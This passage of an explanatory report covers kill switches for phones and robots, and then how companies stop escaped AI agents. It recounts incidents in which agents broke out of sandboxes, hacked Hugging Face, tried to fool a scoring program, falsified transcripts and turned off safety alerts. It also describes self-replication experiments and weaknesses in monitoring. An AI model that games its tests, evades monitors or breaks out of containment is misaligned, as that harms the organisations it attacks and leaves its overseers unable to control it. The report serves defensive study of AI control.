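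CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction* reports that iPhone thefts and robberies in San Francisco fell 40% between 2013 and 2014, after the lock arrived. But all thefts and robberies in the city fell 22%, so iPhone thefts would probably have fallen anyway. For every 100 iPhone thefts in 2013, the general trend would have left 78 in 2014. There were 60, which is 23% fewer. Thefts and robberies of all smartphones fell 27%, only slightly more than thefts and robberies overall.

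Some thieves evidently switched to other phones. WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014) reports that thefts of Samsung products rose as robberies of Apple products fell. New York's attorney general attributed this to criminals choosing phones without a lock. The shift supports the view that locks influence thieves, but it also means the fall in iPhone thefts overstates the benefit to the public. A Wall Street Journal review, as summarised by the telecoms site Commsrisk, found that theft fell in some cities after the locks arrived but not in others.

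The effect can wear off, as it did in London. SC Media's *Smartphone thefts decline following introduction of “kill switch”* reports that the city's monthly phone thefts halved after September 2013. Yet in 2024 the Metropolitan Police recorded 81,439 phone thefts and robberies. The two counts may not cover the same offences, but by then phones were clearly worth stealing again. According to LBC's *'You need to give up'*, about 80% of phones stolen in London were being reactivated abroad. The police blamed security flaws.

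Apple strengthened its locks in 2026, and by June the city's police commissioner, Mark Rowley, put the share at 20% or less. The figure may rise, because recently stolen phones have had less time to reappear.

It is too early to credit the stronger lock with reducing theft. Offences had already fallen 12% in 2025, before Apple's change, while the police were using drones and fast electric bikes against phone thieves. LBC's *Force tech giants to make stolen phones 'unusable bricks'* reports that offences fell 20.6% in the first five months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and Metropolitan Police figures show a 19% fall for the first eight months. If the new lock were deterring many thieves, the decline should have sped up over the summer.

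According to the Metropolitan Police, thieves have also adapted by posing as trusted organisations to trick owners into revealing their passwords, and sometimes by threatening the owners. A password lock cannot distinguish a willing owner from a thief who has obtained the password. Police recovered only 13,998 (2.4%) of the 587,498 phones stolen in London between 2017 and February 2024.

### Stopping without hurting anyone

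Cutting power to a moving machine can be dangerous, unlike locking a phone. A car may stop in the path of a lorry, a robot arm may drop an engine block, and a humanoid robot will usually fall over.

The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, lists three kinds of stop: cutting power immediately, bringing the machine to a controlled halt before cutting power, and halting it with the power still on. Cutting power immediately is the simplest and the hardest to interfere with, but a robot holding a heavy load then needs brakes that engage when the power goes off. Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot has a stop setting that lets it settle on the ground before its motors lose power.

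A vehicle should normally leave the traffic before it stops. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Waymo's robotaxis had repeatedly blocked emergency vehicles in San Francisco, and that collisions are more severe at freeway speeds. But pulling over can also be dangerous. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, another operator. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

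For these reasons, a remote command should usually tell a vehicle to stop but leave the manoeuvre to the vehicle, which can sense its surroundings better than the sender can. If a machine has been stolen, it is safer still to let it finish moving and then prevent it from restarting, as reportedly happened with the harvesters. Operating licences suit this approach because their expiry time is available to the machine in advance, so it can be programmed not to start a journey that it couldn't finish in time.

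A malfunctioning machine is harder to stop safely. A robotaxi that can't recognise a construction zone, for example, may stop in the middle of one. For this reason, the emergency stop on an industrial machine has its own simple circuit, separate from the software that controls normal movement. The circuit has no way to check whether it is a good moment to stop, so the person who triggers it should be able to see the machine.

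An owner can also disable one of a system's activities and leave the rest running. On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company suspended commercial freeway rides that same day in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its cars kept working on city streets, so the company did not have to strand passengers or stop cars in traffic.

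This case was technically easy because Waymo had full control of its cars and no thief was trying to block its instructions. The company could have acted on 5 November, but the suspension came six days later. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, it had also paused freeway rides in May and recalled about 3,800 cars in June. It returned to freeways in July with fixes that evidently weren't enough. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state will now keep its ban until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, which puts the burden of proof on the company, much as an operating licence puts it on the machine.

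### New controllers and spare parts

A lock disables only the component that checks it. In many robots that is the main circuit board, so a thief can replace the board and use the original motors, battery and sensors. A maker can prevent this by having each motor accept instructions only from its original board. Repairers then need the maker's permission to replace a broken board, and a thief may be able to bribe a repairer. AI chips are less vulnerable to having the locked part swapped out if the lock is in the same piece of silicon as the computing circuits.

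Thieves who can't unlock a stolen machine usually sell it for parts. Rowley expects phone thieves to do this, but adds that "there's less profit in that". Selling stolen robots for parts would probably also be less profitable, at least while there are few robots to repair and so few buyers for used parts.

### False triggers

Locks can also stop machines that nobody has stolen. An owner may report the wrong serial number, or a sensor may mistake rough handling for a break-in. The lawful user loses some working time if the lock is reversible, but loses the chip if the lock destroys it, which is why Petrie and Aarne list a low rate of false alarms among their design requirements.

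If tamper sensors misfired on one chip in a thousand each year, a company with 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them. It could absorb that loss, since it would already lose 450 to ordinary faults at the 0.45% rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite. But a shared cause, such as an earthquake or a cooling failure, could set off thousands of sensors on the same day, and the company could not absorb that. Permanent disabling therefore makes sense only where theft is likely and a reversible lock would be too easy to defeat.

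### Theft of the switch

What a thief can do with a stolen key to a remote-disabling system depends on the system's design. If the system uses stop commands, the thief can shut down every machine that accepts the key. If it uses operating licences, the thief can keep stolen chips running indefinitely but can't use the key to stop anyone else's. To stop other people's chips, an attacker would have to destroy the licensor's keys or block renewals until the licences expired.

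Petrie recommends dividing the signing power among several parties. If any three of five keyholders can sign a licence, an attacker needs three keys to forge a licence and has to destroy three to end renewals. Requiring all five makes forgery harder, but then losing one key stops every chip, unless there is a backup. Sharing the power also delays stop commands, because three keyholders have to respond before anyone can stop a runaway robot. Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft affects only part of the supply.

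An attacker often doesn't need the key, because an ordinary login to the control system is enough. In 2010 a man who had lost his job at a car dealership in Austin, Texas, used a former colleague's account to disable customers' cars and set off their horns. He did this through devices the dealership had installed to immobilise the cars of customers who fell behind on payments. More than 100 drivers were affected before the dealership worked out the cause. Cryptography would not have helped, because the commands came from the genuine system. Requiring a second person to approve any command that affects more than a few machines would have limited the damage.

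Commercial robots have had more basic weaknesses. In 2025 security researchers reported that several models from the Chinese maker Unitree used the same secret key on every robot to protect wireless set-up. Anyone who knew the key could take full control of a robot within radio range, and a compromised robot could spread the attack to others nearby. An attacker with full control may be able to shut the robot down or make it ignore its owner's stop command. A stop circuit that the robot's main computer can't alter would still work, but usually only for someone close enough to press the button.

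## Stopping an escaped agent from inside the company that runs it

If the company that owns a model's weights also runs the model on its own computers, it can stop an escaped agent by refusing to run the model for it, because the agent can't do anything new without fresh output. The company doesn't need to find the agent or send it a stop command, which could be blocked, as when a thief wraps a stolen phone in foil. The hard parts are noticing that an agent has escaped and deciding to stop it before it does much harm.

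### Five places to stop an agent

The narrowest measure is to end a single run (one agent's attempt at one task), which does little harm if the alarm is false. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, trained for long tasks, that misbehaved in ways the company's earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused its staff's access, then restored limited access after adding a monitor that follows a whole run and giving users more control. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

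Ending one run doesn't help much if other agents are doing the same work. Revoking a credential they share affects them all. But an agent that has gained administrator rights may be able to create new accounts, and the company can't revoke a password for somebody else's service.

Cutting network access protects outsiders even if the company doesn't yet know which agent is responsible. The agents keep running, though, and can still damage the company's own systems.

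The company can also stop the computing job that the agent is part of. A job is a piece of work that the company schedules on its chips, such as a training run or an evaluation. A large job can include thousands of agents, and stopping it ends all of them, along with any harmless work in it. Programs that the agents have left on other machines may keep running, but they get no new instructions from the model.

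Finally, the company can block access to the weights so that nobody can start a new job with the model. Its own researchers would lose access too. This works only if the company knows about every checkpoint and every other model it has trained from the same weights.

### Warnings in May and June

OpenAI had to use all five measures in July 2026, when agents it was testing got past their network restrictions and broke into Hugging Face. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well agents can break into software. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated computers meant to have no internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them.

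Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. About 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and seem to have sought information about the program that scored their answers so that they could fool it. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

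OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the Hugging Face incident. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams saw agents in late May using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped.

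They may have reached that decision because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so an alert about an attack could look like the test working as intended. But the responders had also found that the agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network, neither of which was part of the test. OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation and restarted it later with little lost.

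On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the same internal service and caused an outage. The next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route they knew about. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. The people leading the response didn't understand why the message board mattered, even though colleagues had seen it in May.

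The repair covered credentials and the network but not the model. The internal research model had been in training during the weeks when agents could use the earlier message board and reach the internet, and OpenAI later found that training had rewarded such behaviour. Rebuilding the service removed the old messages, but the model kept what it had learned. Gruetzemacher warns against this mistake of relaxing containment before removing the threat.

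### From escape to shutdown

Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. The times below are in UTC and come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date and time | Event | Time since agents reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet | 0 |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers | 3 days 5 hours |
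| 13 July | The intrusion at Hugging Face ends | 5 days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing its source | 8 days |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity | 11 days 12 hours |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation runs | 11 days 18 hours |
| 20 July | The two companies link their investigations | 12 days |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports the model family shut down and locks its weights | 15 days |
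| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more checkpoint | 21 days |

OpenAI first stopped agents on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Wijk and colleagues found that activity on the message board peaked on 11 July and that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons they couldn't establish. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access the next day. OpenAI's stops on 19 July ended a separate intrusion into its own research systems.

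That intrusion also set off the alert, so OpenAI's discovery was partly luck. OpenAI says the intrusion played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and if the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, the alert would not have gone off. Hugging Face might have traced the attack anyway, because the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its investigation.

The agents extended their access during the five-and-a-half-hour delay after the alert. At 14:43 they were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. Shortly before 16:00 they gained full control of an underlying machine, and at 16:48 they created a new administrator account. Responders needed some of this time to work out that the activity came from ExploitGym. If they had been able to pause every evaluation that could reach the affected service while they investigated,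 they could probably have prevented most of this activity.

### Matching the credentials

Hugging Face knew by 16 July that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but not which model the system used. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

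Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. The responders told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack.

This match alone was not conclusive, because the agents had started with credentials that people had accidentally left exposed online, and another intruder could have found them too. But Hugging Face had also come across OpenAI's server name and the same outside storage account, which made coincidence very unlikely.

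The companies identified the agents by comparing ordinary security records, without using an agent ID or a model fingerprint. This worked because both companies had kept good records and were willing to share what they found. A victim would have got much less help if the attacker had run a model on rented computers and didn't want to be identified.

### Shutting down the model family

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created, shut down six of the agents' own programs, and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running and at first cut off every job in that research environment from outside networks.

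On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found credentials that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator rights. Isolating one model would therefore not have been enough, and OpenAI had to rebuild the affected systems as well as stop the agents.

By 23 July OpenAI had reports that every job using the main research model's family had been shut down, and it had locked the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found another checkpoint from the family, which had been receiving little traffic. The company moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations, and began changing the keys that protect them.

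The late checkpoint shows how a company can lose track of copies of its own models. Researchers use checkpoints to start new experiments, so a model that misbehaves may have related models under other names. At this stage, a faster off switch would probably have helped OpenAI less than an up-to-date list of all checkpoints showing where each is stored, which jobs use it and which models descend from it.

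If the company quarantines the weights instead of deleting them, investigators can still run the model under strict controls to learn why it misbehaved. But a usable copy also remains, so its storage needs better protection than the research systems the agents had just broken into.

The account of the shutdown comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, but their review did not cover its investigation or repairs. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings. OpenAI's report also includes several embarrassing details, such as the decision in June and the checkpoint it overlooked, which make the account more credible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

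### Anthropic, Meta and other incidents

Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which models reached real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. Since three developers have had such failures, a peculiarity of OpenAI's network is unlikely to explain the problem.

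The companies drew different conclusions about pausing, however. OpenAI stopped some of its training in August. Anthropic had argued days earlier that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A company may believe its safeguards are holding because it hasn't noticed a failure yet, as OpenAI presumably did on 10 July, so that condition is difficult to check from the inside.

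More cases involving OpenAI's agents have since come to light. TechSpot reports that in June one of OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government site for Medicare statistics, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company is still working through petabytes of logs of its agents' activity, so an owner can hold a complete record of an escape for months without knowing it happened.

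### Pauses and faster alerts

After the July incident, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. In August it paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for its results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company was also worried about Astra, a forthcoming model that might have critical hacking abilities.

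OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Automated systems now check a model's internal activity as it produces each token, then pass anything suspicious to other AI systems that examine the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, it expects them to pause the activity. This monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

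Under the new rule, staff need a reason to let an evaluation continue, whereas on 27 June the evaluation continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. In August OpenAI was also building a system to end evaluations automatically if the people it had alerted didn't respond within a short time.

OpenAI tested the monitoring by replaying the records of the July incident. In the replay, an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI seems to have counted from the night of 9 July, when an agent broke out of its sandbox and got online. An alert 30 minutes after the first internet access on 8 July would have come about 76 hours before the breach. The result is encouraging,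 but OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the test.

### The stop that failed in September

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically, as OpenAI had expected it to. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that this caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement.

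OpenAI had cut the time it took to detect an escape from eleven and a half days to 15 minutes. The time from an alert to stopping the agent had fallen much less, from about five and a half hours to a little over two and a half. That was still five times the 30 minutes that the August rule gave staff to clear an alert or pause the activity.

An automatic stop that triggers only when staff fail to respond would not have helped, because someone did respond. A safer system would start a countdown after a serious alert and stop the run at the end unless someone had explicitly cleared the alert. Acknowledging the alert would show that someone was looking at the problem, but the countdown would continue.

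OpenAI described the September incident as much less severe than some earlier ones. It still paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October, and decided not to resume training the model involved. A pause this broad is expensive, but it makes sense when a company has just learned that both its network restrictions and its automatic stop have failed, because it can't be confident that other runs are safe until it knows why.

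### The 35-second halt

On 9 November OpenAI announced a central halt system called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job gets an identifier when it starts. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. If a monitor or researcher has ordered the job to stop, the software refuses the request.

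Control Room in effect licenses computing jobs. A revoked licence can keep working for up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions, so that it doesn't have to check each of a huge number of requests separately. OpenAI wants to reduce this delay to zero.

The design's main strength is that the check takes place in the software that runs the model. Researchers constantly write and change the code for their own jobs, so a stop function in that code might be missing or broken. Far fewer programs run the models, so they are a better place for a control that has to work every time.

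If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request. Such a short licence would be impractical for a robot or a harvester, but OpenAI can accept the risk for research, where an interruption mostly wastes time and computing power. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, OpenAI applied this rule to frontier models first, and it continually checks whether anyone is running models outside the system.

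CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a stopped job's ordinary programs may keep running without further output from the model. If an agent has already written a program that copies files, for example, refusing the agent's next request won't stop the copying. OpenAI would have to end that program or cut its network connection separately. CIOL also reports that OpenAI has given no figures for how often it has used Control Room to stop jobs, or how often false alerts have caused it to intervene.

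The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor orders the stop. Under the August targets, staff could take 30 minutes to receive an alert and another 30 to assess it, so the halt would account for about 1% of the total time. On 11 July, agents took less than half that hour, 26 minutes, to get from the first secrets they obtained at Hugging Face to posting working credentials where other agents could use them. Control Room will therefore make the most difference if OpenAI lets its monitors order stops without waiting for a person, which the system allows. This will cause more false stops, but they seem worth accepting for a training run or evaluation.

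Stopping agents faster also depends on alerts that they can't interfere with. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened and turned off alerts in a system that monitors its models. The company said it had no "satisfying explanation" for this, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026).

The July records are also in some doubt. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately see. Both statements may be correct if the monitors use a separate record, and keeping such a record out of the agents' reach is worthwhile.

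OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published nine days after the Control Room announcement, treats the halt as one safeguard among several. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the research systems. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. Several independent safeguards are better than one, particularly since the sandbox failed in July and the automatic stop failed in September.

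### An easier case than stolen weights

OpenAI's account of the July incident mentions no theft of model weights. Agents ran programs on Hugging Face's servers and on a machine belonging to a customer of another cloud company, but the models directing them stayed on computers under OpenAI's control. OpenAI could have cut off the models' output at any point from 8 July onwards. The incident is good evidence that a company can stop even hundreds of cooperating agents once it notices them and decides to act, but it provides little evidence about what happens after a model's weights leave the company's control.

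The agents also don't seem to have been trying to avoid shutdown. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scoring program, and OpenAI found little sign that the agents aimed to deceive human reviewers. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, objects to calling such models "rogue". She argues in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* that people are confusing autonomy with a badly designed reward for a task the model had been told to do.

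Khlaaf's explanation fits the evidence about motive fairly well, but the choice of word matters less to Hugging Face, which had to deal with the intrusion either way. Motive matters for judging OpenAI's controls because agents that wanted to stay running would have had reason to avoid the activity inside OpenAI's network that set off the alert on 19 July, and to copy their weights while they still had time.

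The agents probably had enough time to copy out a model's weights. They were online for eleven and a half days before the alert, and a steady connection of one gigabit per second could transfer the 2.8 terabytes of a model like Kimi K3 in a little over six hours. They would first have needed access to the weights and a good enough connection, and neither is certain. The transfer would also have been much easier to spot than a 731-megabyte private file they did download, because it would have been about 3,800 times as large. OpenAI has since added monitoring for unusually large transfers, which is a sensible precaution because Control Room can't block requests to a copy running on someone else's computer.

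## Stopping copies that run on other people's computers

A company can stop running a model on its own computers. If a copy of the weights is running on a stranger's server, the company has to find that server and get somebody else to switch it off, because computer-misuse laws generally forbid the company from hacking into it. Stopping the model is much harder if the copy can make further copies.

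### Whether models can copy themselves

Models can now break into other people's computers and install working copies there, at least on badly defended machines. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at the safety research group Palisade Research in which a prompt told each model to break into a particular server, obtain the login details, and install a model and its agent program there. An attempt counted as successful if the new copy answered requests.

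Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on a single data-centre GPU, succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36, compared with 2 of 36 for Opus 4, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier. The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of a Qwen model instead. These figures exclude refusals, which were common for some models. GPT-5.4, for example, refused in 46 of 82 runs.

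In the longest test, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. Nobody helped it after the first prompt. The researchers then ended the test, although the last copy could have continued.

The targets were easy, however. Each had one planted weakness and no other defences, and the researchers chose which machines to attack. Nobody tried to remove the copies, so the test is weak evidence of how long they would survive. It also doesn't show that a model would spread without instructions. Air and colleagues cite an earlier study on this, in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when under operational pressure and given access to a cluster of computers.

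Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, argues in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* that a well-monitored company would notice 100 gigabytes crossing its network every time an agent hacked a new host. This is a good objection for large private models but a weaker one for public models, because some of Palisade's agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the previous machine. Such a download might look like ordinary work at a company that works with AI.

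Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes another experiment, in which an agent copied itself in about 37% of attempts. The agent found a weakness in about 80% of attempts, exploited it in about 53% of those cases, and copied itself in 88% of the cases where it did so. It had ready-made tools to help with the copying.

In October 2026 Anthropic published tests of self-replication in smaller models, which might spread through cheap household devices. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (2026) reports that models with fewer than 30 billion weights could carry out the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed it in tests with some of the security removed. Anthropic expected small models to complete the sequence by the end of 2026 if they kept improving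 at their past rate.

AI copies that run on household devices still look weak. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a hostile commentary that quotes Anthropic's post, reports that 15 linked TV boxes ran a Google model at 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes about 43 minutes. GLM-5.2 was too big for such devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a small model on each target.

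Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the post, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). That seems fair about the TV boxes, but data-centre machines are the more serious concern. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Warns Smaller AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres. Palisade's copies did spread between rented data-centre machines, though the researchers had made those machines vulnerable.

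### Tracing a copy to its host

Somebody first has to notice the copy. A company may find its GPUs busy when nobody has scheduled work, or a cloud customer may get a bill for servers no employee ordered. Many victims probably notice nothing. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (2026) suggests that the break-ins by Claude models at three organisations might otherwise have gone undetected.

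The most common clue is a network address. Public registries show which company holds each block of addresses, and that company's records may show which customer was using a particular address at a given time. The investigator needs the exact time because providers reassign addresses. The address may also belong to another victim whose machine the agent is using as a relay, in which case the investigator has to repeat the search from that machine.

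Account and payment records can help investigators trace an agent when addresses don't. An agent that rents a server needs an account with the provider and some way to pay. Payments in most cryptocurrencies appear on a public ledger, so anyone can follow the money from one wallet to the next, but the ledger doesn't include the wallet holders' names. Investigators can usually identify a holder only when the money reaches an exchange that checks its customers' identities.

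Once the owner has identified the host, the next step depends on why the copy is there. A cloud provider that unknowingly rented a server to a thief can suspend the account under its terms of service. A company whose server was hacked will also want the copy gone, but may lack the staff to remove it thoroughly. If the host is running the copy on purpose, only a court or the police are likely to stop it.

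The host should save the server's memory and disk as evidence before shutting it down. If investigators know of several copies, they should try to stop them all at the same time. Otherwise the remaining copies can move themselves to other computers, or a thief watching them can do it.

Dormant copies are the hardest to find because they make no connections and use no computing power. The host has to search for large weight files, programs set to start later, and backups. Palisade's researchers restarted copies from saved images of the machines because it was a convenient way to run the next stage of their experiment. An IT department could restart a copy by accident if it restored a server from last week's backup.

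Searching for weight files works best when the weights haven't changed. The small models in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) write the code and training material for new models, which learn from scratch, instead of copying their own weights. Most of these experiments use models with no more than 1.2 million weights, which are far too small to work as useful agents. But if larger models could replicate this way, comparing weights probably wouldn't link the new models to the stolen original.

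### How fast removal has to be

Suppose that copies double every six hours. Starting from one copy, the number after t hours is:

N(t) = 2^(t/6)

If the number of copies doubles every six hours, one copy becomes 16 after 24 hours and 256 after 48. This is a continuous growth rate of ln 2 ÷ 6, or about 11.5% an hour, so responders have to remove copies at a higher rate to reduce their number. With 256 copies, they have to remove more than about 30 an hour.

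If responders remove 10% of the copies an hour, the number of copies still doubles about every 45 hours. If they remove 20%, it halves about every eight hours, and reducing 256 copies to one takes about 66 hours. Responders who began a day earlier, with 16 copies, would need 33 hours at the same rate.

The six-hour figure is only an illustration. Anthropic's post, as Freedom Bunker quotes it, suggests a doubling time of days for copies on household devices. If it were three days, removing slightly more than 1% an hour would be enough.

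Palisade's public simulator gives a much faster rate. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, it produced 13,000 simulated copies in 12 hours, using the success rates and copying times measured for Claude Opus. At that rate, the number of copies doubles about every 53 minutes. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of vulnerable machines, and the researchers call the result an upper limit.

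In practice, growth would slow as the copies ran out of poorly secured machines with suitable GPUs. Removal would probably slow too, because responders would find the most conspicuous copies first. It therefore makes sense to fix the weakness that lets the copies spread as well as to remove them. In the six-hour example, a security update that made half of all copying attempts fail would cut the required removal rate to about 6% an hour.

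### Agents with no operator

Some developers have deliberately built agents that nobody can direct. In October 2024 the AI company Nous Research and a team from the blockchain company Flashbots gave an agent sole control of an account on X. They ran the agent in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's host can't normally read. Attestation, a way to verify what code is running there, can show outsiders that the agent is running the published program and that its creators have kept no hidden way in.

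Such an agent can also have its own money. Its program generates the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet inside the sealed environment, so nobody else can spend the money. The agent uses it to pay for its server and, if it doesn't run its own model, for access to someone else's. If its creators have kept no credentials, they can't revoke or change anything, so a court order against them achieves little.

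The host can still switch off the machine, although it can't see what the agent is doing. The agent also needs money to keep running. With $10,000, it can rent a GPU at $2 an hour for about seven months, or longer if it earns or receives more. Issuers of some cryptocurrencies tied to the dollar can freeze the coins in a particular wallet, but bitcoin has no issuer to do this.

An agent can also spread without copying any weights. The forum post *Personality self-replicators* describes agents that copy only the instructions and files that make up their character, then call a commercial model over the internet. The company that serves the model could cut off every copy at once if it could recognise them among its customers. According to the post, such agents are likely to run their own models increasingly often as open models improve, which would remove this weak point.

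### Takedowns of botnets

The closest tested precedent is the removal of botnets, which are networks of hacked computers that criminals control remotely. The owners of these computers usually don't know anything is wrong, and asking them one by one takes too long, so police ask a court for permission to act on all the machines at once.

In August 2023 the FBI and several European police forces took down Qakbot, a botnet that criminals used to spread ransomware. The FBI had gained access to the botnet's control system and identified more than 700,000 infected computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States. With court warrants, it redirected their traffic to its own servers and made the computers download a program that uninstalled Qakbot. The US authorities also seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency.

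The operation led to no arrests, and security researchers saw new Qakbot emails by December. In 2025 US prosecutors charged the alleged leader, a Russian living in Moscow, and said he had carried on by other methods. The takedown quickly cleaned a huge number of machines but didn't stop the people behind Qakbot.

The Qakbot method worked because the infected computers obeyed a central control system that the FBI could take over. A self-copying model may not have one. Anthropic warned that "there's no centralized point to shut off", according to Geo News. Removing such copies may still be possible. In 2014 the FBI and its partners disrupted GameOver Zeus, a botnet whose machines passed instructions among themselves. But those machines found each other by fixed rules, which investigators could study and exploit. An agent could choose a different arrangement on each machine.

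AI copies can run on far fewer computers than Qakbot could. Qakbot worked on almost any Windows computer, whereas even the smaller models in Palisade's tests used a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Most machines with such a GPU are in data centres, whose operators can look for unexplained GPU use. Defenders would lose much of this advantage if smaller models ran well on ordinary computers.

### Stopping an agent with a message

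Outsiders who can't reach an agent's computer may still control something the agent reads. KILLBENCH, a set of tests in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026), measures whether text on a web page can make an agent abandon a harmful task. The tasks include collecting people's personal details and scanning a website for weaknesses. Lee and colleagues put a message on the second page each agent visited and recorded whether the agent stopped there, stopped later, or carried on to the end.

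They tried four kinds of message. The first three were a direct order to stop, a legal warning that cited computer-misuse laws, and a string of characters that a program had optimised to make models refuse. Other models wrote the fourth, AutoGuard, and refined it by trial and error to persuade the agent that its task was illegitimate.

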